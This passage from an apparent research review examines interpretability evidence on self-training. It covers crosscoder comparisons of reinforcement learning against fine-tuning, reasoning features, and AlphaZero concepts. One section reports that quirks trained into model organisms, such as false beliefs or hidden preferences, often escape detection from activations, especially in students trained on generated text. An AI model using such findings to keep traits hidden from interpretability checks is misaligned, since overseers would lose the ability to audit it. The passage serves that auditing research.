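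A real SAE has less freedom to rotate, since its sparsity penalty favours some directions over others. The argument shows only that information can spread in this way, and Gemma had no such lasting loss. The team also adapted its old dictionaries instead of training new ones, which might have included entries for Pythia that hold the information in one place. Each loop ran only once, so the difference between the two models could partly be chance.

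The main results are averages over whole dictionaries and probing tasks, so they don't show which features weakened, or whether features for rare subjects were lost first, as the loss of rare words from samples might suggest. To find out, researchers could track each dictionary entry on both the model's own output and a fixed collection of real text. If an entry stops activating on the model's output but still activates on real text, the model has stopped generating something it can still detect, as probably happened with glasses in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' VAE. If it stops activating on both, the network has either lost the feature or now represents it in another direction. Retraining the dictionary would help distinguish these cases.

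### Before and after reinforcement learning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on loops that improve a model. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, they compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a teacher's written solutions, using the same mathematics problems for both. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B each way, then used crosscoders to compare the trained models with the originals.

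For each crosscoder entry, they calculated

$$\frac{\|d^{\text{new}}\|_1}{\|d^{\text{old}}\|_1+\|d^{\text{new}}\|_1}$$

where $d^{\text{old}}$ and $d^{\text{new}}$ are the entry's directions in the original and trained models. A value of 0.5 means that both models represent the feature about equally, and 0.8 means that the new direction is four times as long. Most entries were near 0.5 after either kind of training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions produced many entries above 0.8 and also some near zero, which only the original model used. Reinforcement learning produced few of either.

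The scores fit this difference. Both methods greatly improved the smaller model's mathematics. On science questions, its score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning but fell to 51.8% with fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that preserving the old features preserved the ability, since the two methods also used different training text.

Shi and colleagues also report that fine-tuning settles early on a stable set of new features, while reinforcement learning keeps changing which features are most distinctive. I trust this finding less because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and, as they point out, entries in separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. Reinforcement learning also leaves few entries that clearly belong to the new model, so small errors could easily reorder the top 50.

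To find features that cause the improvement, they took questions from five non-mathematical benchmarks that the original model got wrong and the trained one got right. They kept the features that were more active in the trained model on all five benchmarks, which left 50 for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. Switching these features off in the trained models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Strengthening them in the original models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

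The second result is weaker than it looks. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, mostly with four or five options. A model that abandons a wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a quarter to a third of the time, and most of the correction rates were around or below that level. The main results include no comparison with random entries, which would have shown how many corrections any strong disturbance produces. The interventions had similar effects on two benchmarks that the team hadn't used to select the entries, but those corrections could also be due to chance.

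Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. This is plausible for at least one result. On a five-option multiple-choice test of common sense, the smaller model started at 20.1%, about the same as guessing, and reached 50.5% after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The training more likely helped the model use what it already knew than taught it common sense through mathematics problems. The larger model already scored 77.6% on the same test and didn't improve.

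*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly suggests that models trained to reason at length mainly learn when to use operations such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, and that the base model can already perform them. The paper tests this by trying to rebuild the difference between the base and trained models from interpretable parts and measuring how much of the trained model's performance this recovers. This is a stricter test than listing the features that differ, because a list can look convincing even if it leaves out whatever causes the improvement.

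Training can still add features. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) used a crosscoder to look for features that make a reasoning model more or less likely to write "wait", a word that often precedes a change of approach. The base model shared many of these features, but a considerable number existed only in the reasoning model, especially among those that make "wait" less likely. Steering some of the features made the model finish its answer or continue reasoning. So even if the base model could already backtrack, when the reasoning model does so may depend on features that training created.

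*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning to one feature, but the size of the effect depends on how the researchers built the crosscoder. In one of the paper's tests, tool use changed by 51 points with one crosscoder and 14 with another.

### The same behaviour with different internal traces

Comparisons of this kind assume that similar changes in behaviour are similarly easy to detect inside a model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known quirk. They built 61 from two open models with about a billion parameters. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

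The team trained each quirk into a model in seven ways. For six of them, it fine-tuned on example conversations, fine-tuned on documents that implied the quirk, or used direct preference optimisation, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, it built the quirk into the preference data of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise in practice. The team adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often. It then tried to detect the quirk from activations, using steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

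Detection depended strongly on the training method, and also on the quirk and the model. Quirks from the more realistic preference training were often among the hardest to find. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of its main results. The models are small, but the findings are a reason for caution about the contrast Shi and colleagues found between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning may change more features, or its changes may be easier for a crosscoder to find.

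The most relevant result for self-training comes from 96 further models, which learned the quirks from conversations that other models had generated. Szablewski and colleagues tried to match each student's behaviour to its teacher's, yet the quirks were generally much harder to detect in the students. A student may therefore have a trait even if a search of its activations finds no sign of it. The team gave students and teachers different base models to avoid subliminal learning, so traces might be easier to find in a self-training loop, where the base model is the same.

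### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, is a rare case in which researchers have examined the concepts inside a system that improved greatly through its own output. McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its activations at successive points in training to predict human chess concepts such as material balance or king safety. The probes predicted many of these concepts more accurately as the network improved. This shows that self-training can develop features that people recognise without learning them from people, though a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use to choose moves.

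Schut and colleagues then looked for concepts that human players might not have. They searched for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and favoured directions that human games didn't account for well. They also checked whether another network could learn each concept by training on selected positions. Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. Their results improved after the study phase, though some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Four players are also too few to say how well the concepts would transfer to other players.

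AlphaZero plays a game instead of generating text or images, and the rules of chess determine exactly who has won. The chess results are therefore better evidence about what models can learn from self-training with a reliable verifier than about training on generated text in general.
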